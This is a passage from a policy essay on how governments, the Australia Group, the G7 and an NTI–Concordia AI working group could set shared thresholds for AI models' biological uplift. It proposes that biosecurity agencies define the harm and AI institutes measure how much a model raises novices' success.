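The next review conference is in 2027. Even if governments approve an advisory mechanism there, its scientists will need time to start work, and AI will be one of many subjects they cover. They could usefully describe which kinds of help from AI would cause most concern, but could hardly keep up with models that change every few months.

The Australia Group is a better fit for some of the work. All of the Network's ten members except Singapore and Kenya belong to it, and its members have long experience turning a shared list into national rules. Britain has already presented a paper to the group on the risks from AI. But the group works by listing organisms, equipment, related technology and the like. That suits a knowledge boundary much better than a capability threshold, because a model can help a novice a great deal without containing anything on a list. Export controls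 also apply when something crosses a border, while a model may cause harm in the country where it was made.

Britain proposed and helped set up a G7 working group on biological weapons. Because the group has so few members, it could agree on a definition of serious harm faster than the Convention could. It includes the home governments of the leading Western developers, as well as Germany and Italy, which have no separate seats in the Network. But like the Network, it leaves out China, and its definition would be another standard that countries such as Kenya had no part in writing.

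The only group in the table that includes Chinese experts and works on AI testing is a non-governmental working group. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, set it up with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. SecureBio, which tests models for biological abilities, provides technical advice. The group will compare published test methods from different countries, develop shared terms, and define the minimum that testers should report about every result. It will also study how different standards of evidence and thresholds for action change what people do with a result.

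A shared threshold would need this work. If a Chinese and a British team each reported that success had doubled, the group's reporting standard could show that one had tested students with a week of training and the other had tested complete beginners. But the group's conclusions will be voluntary, and its experts can't commit their governments. The Network could adopt the group's terms and reporting standard, so that its results would at least be comparable with Chinese ones before any government agreed on a threshold.

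### Letting biosecurity bodies define the harm and institutes measure the model

No single body has everything needed to set a threshold, so it makes sense to divide the job. Biosecurity bodies would define the harm and identify the most important barriers to it, and AI institutes would measure how much a model lowers those barriers.

British MPs have proposed a similar division of roles for AI risks in general. In *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons select committee recommends that ministers decide which risks society should accept, that UK AISI provide the technical evidence, and that a separate regulator enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, or prohibit a release.

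For biology, this could work as follows. Suppose a weapons-prevention agency concludes from secret evidence that most novices would fail at one practical stage. It chooses a harmless exercise that is difficult for the same reasons. Ministers decide that a model needs extra safeguards if it doubles novices' success at the exercise, judged by the top of the uncertainty range. The AI institute then tests a model and finds that it raises success by a factor of 1.6, with a range of 1.1 to 2.3. Because 2.3 is above 2, the regulator requires the safeguards.

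In this case the institute only reports a number, and others have decided in advance which numbers count as too dangerous. This makes the institute's dependence on developers less of a problem, because it has no discretion that a company could try to influence. The agency also cannot adjust the threshold to suit a particular company after seeing the result.

The weak point is the choice of exercise, which requires both kinds of expertise. If the agency chose alone, it might pick a realistic exercise that is impossible to test, such as a project that takes a novice two years. If the institute chose alone, it might prefer a written task, which is faster and cheaper. The choice could determine the result, because mid-2025 models helped novices far more with computer tasks than in the laboratory. The agency and the institute should both approve the exercise before anyone tests a model.

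The institute also has to report what it learns back to the agency. Testers may discover that a model helps in a way the agency didn't expect, for instance by steering a novice towards an easier route instead of helping with the hardest stage. If the agency never updated its definition of the harm, the institute would keep measuring help with a stage that attackers could now avoid. A yearly review would catch some of these changes, and any surprising result should prompt an urgent one.

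Dividing the work is harder for ten governments than for one. Each has its own weapons experts with their own secrets, and those experts might identify different barriers. The governments would not have to share the evidence behind their views, but they would have to agree on the harm, the exercise and the size of the increase. The Australia Group or the G7 could host the discussion of the harm, and the Network could work out the test. Singapore and Kenya would need an invitation to the discussion of the harm, and China would need an invitation to both.

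Britain could try the arrangement at home first. CPACC and UK AISI could choose a harmless exercise for a single stage, ministers could announce what increase would concern them, and the institute could run the test on models it already has. This would require a new law only if the government wanted to force a developer to respond to the result.
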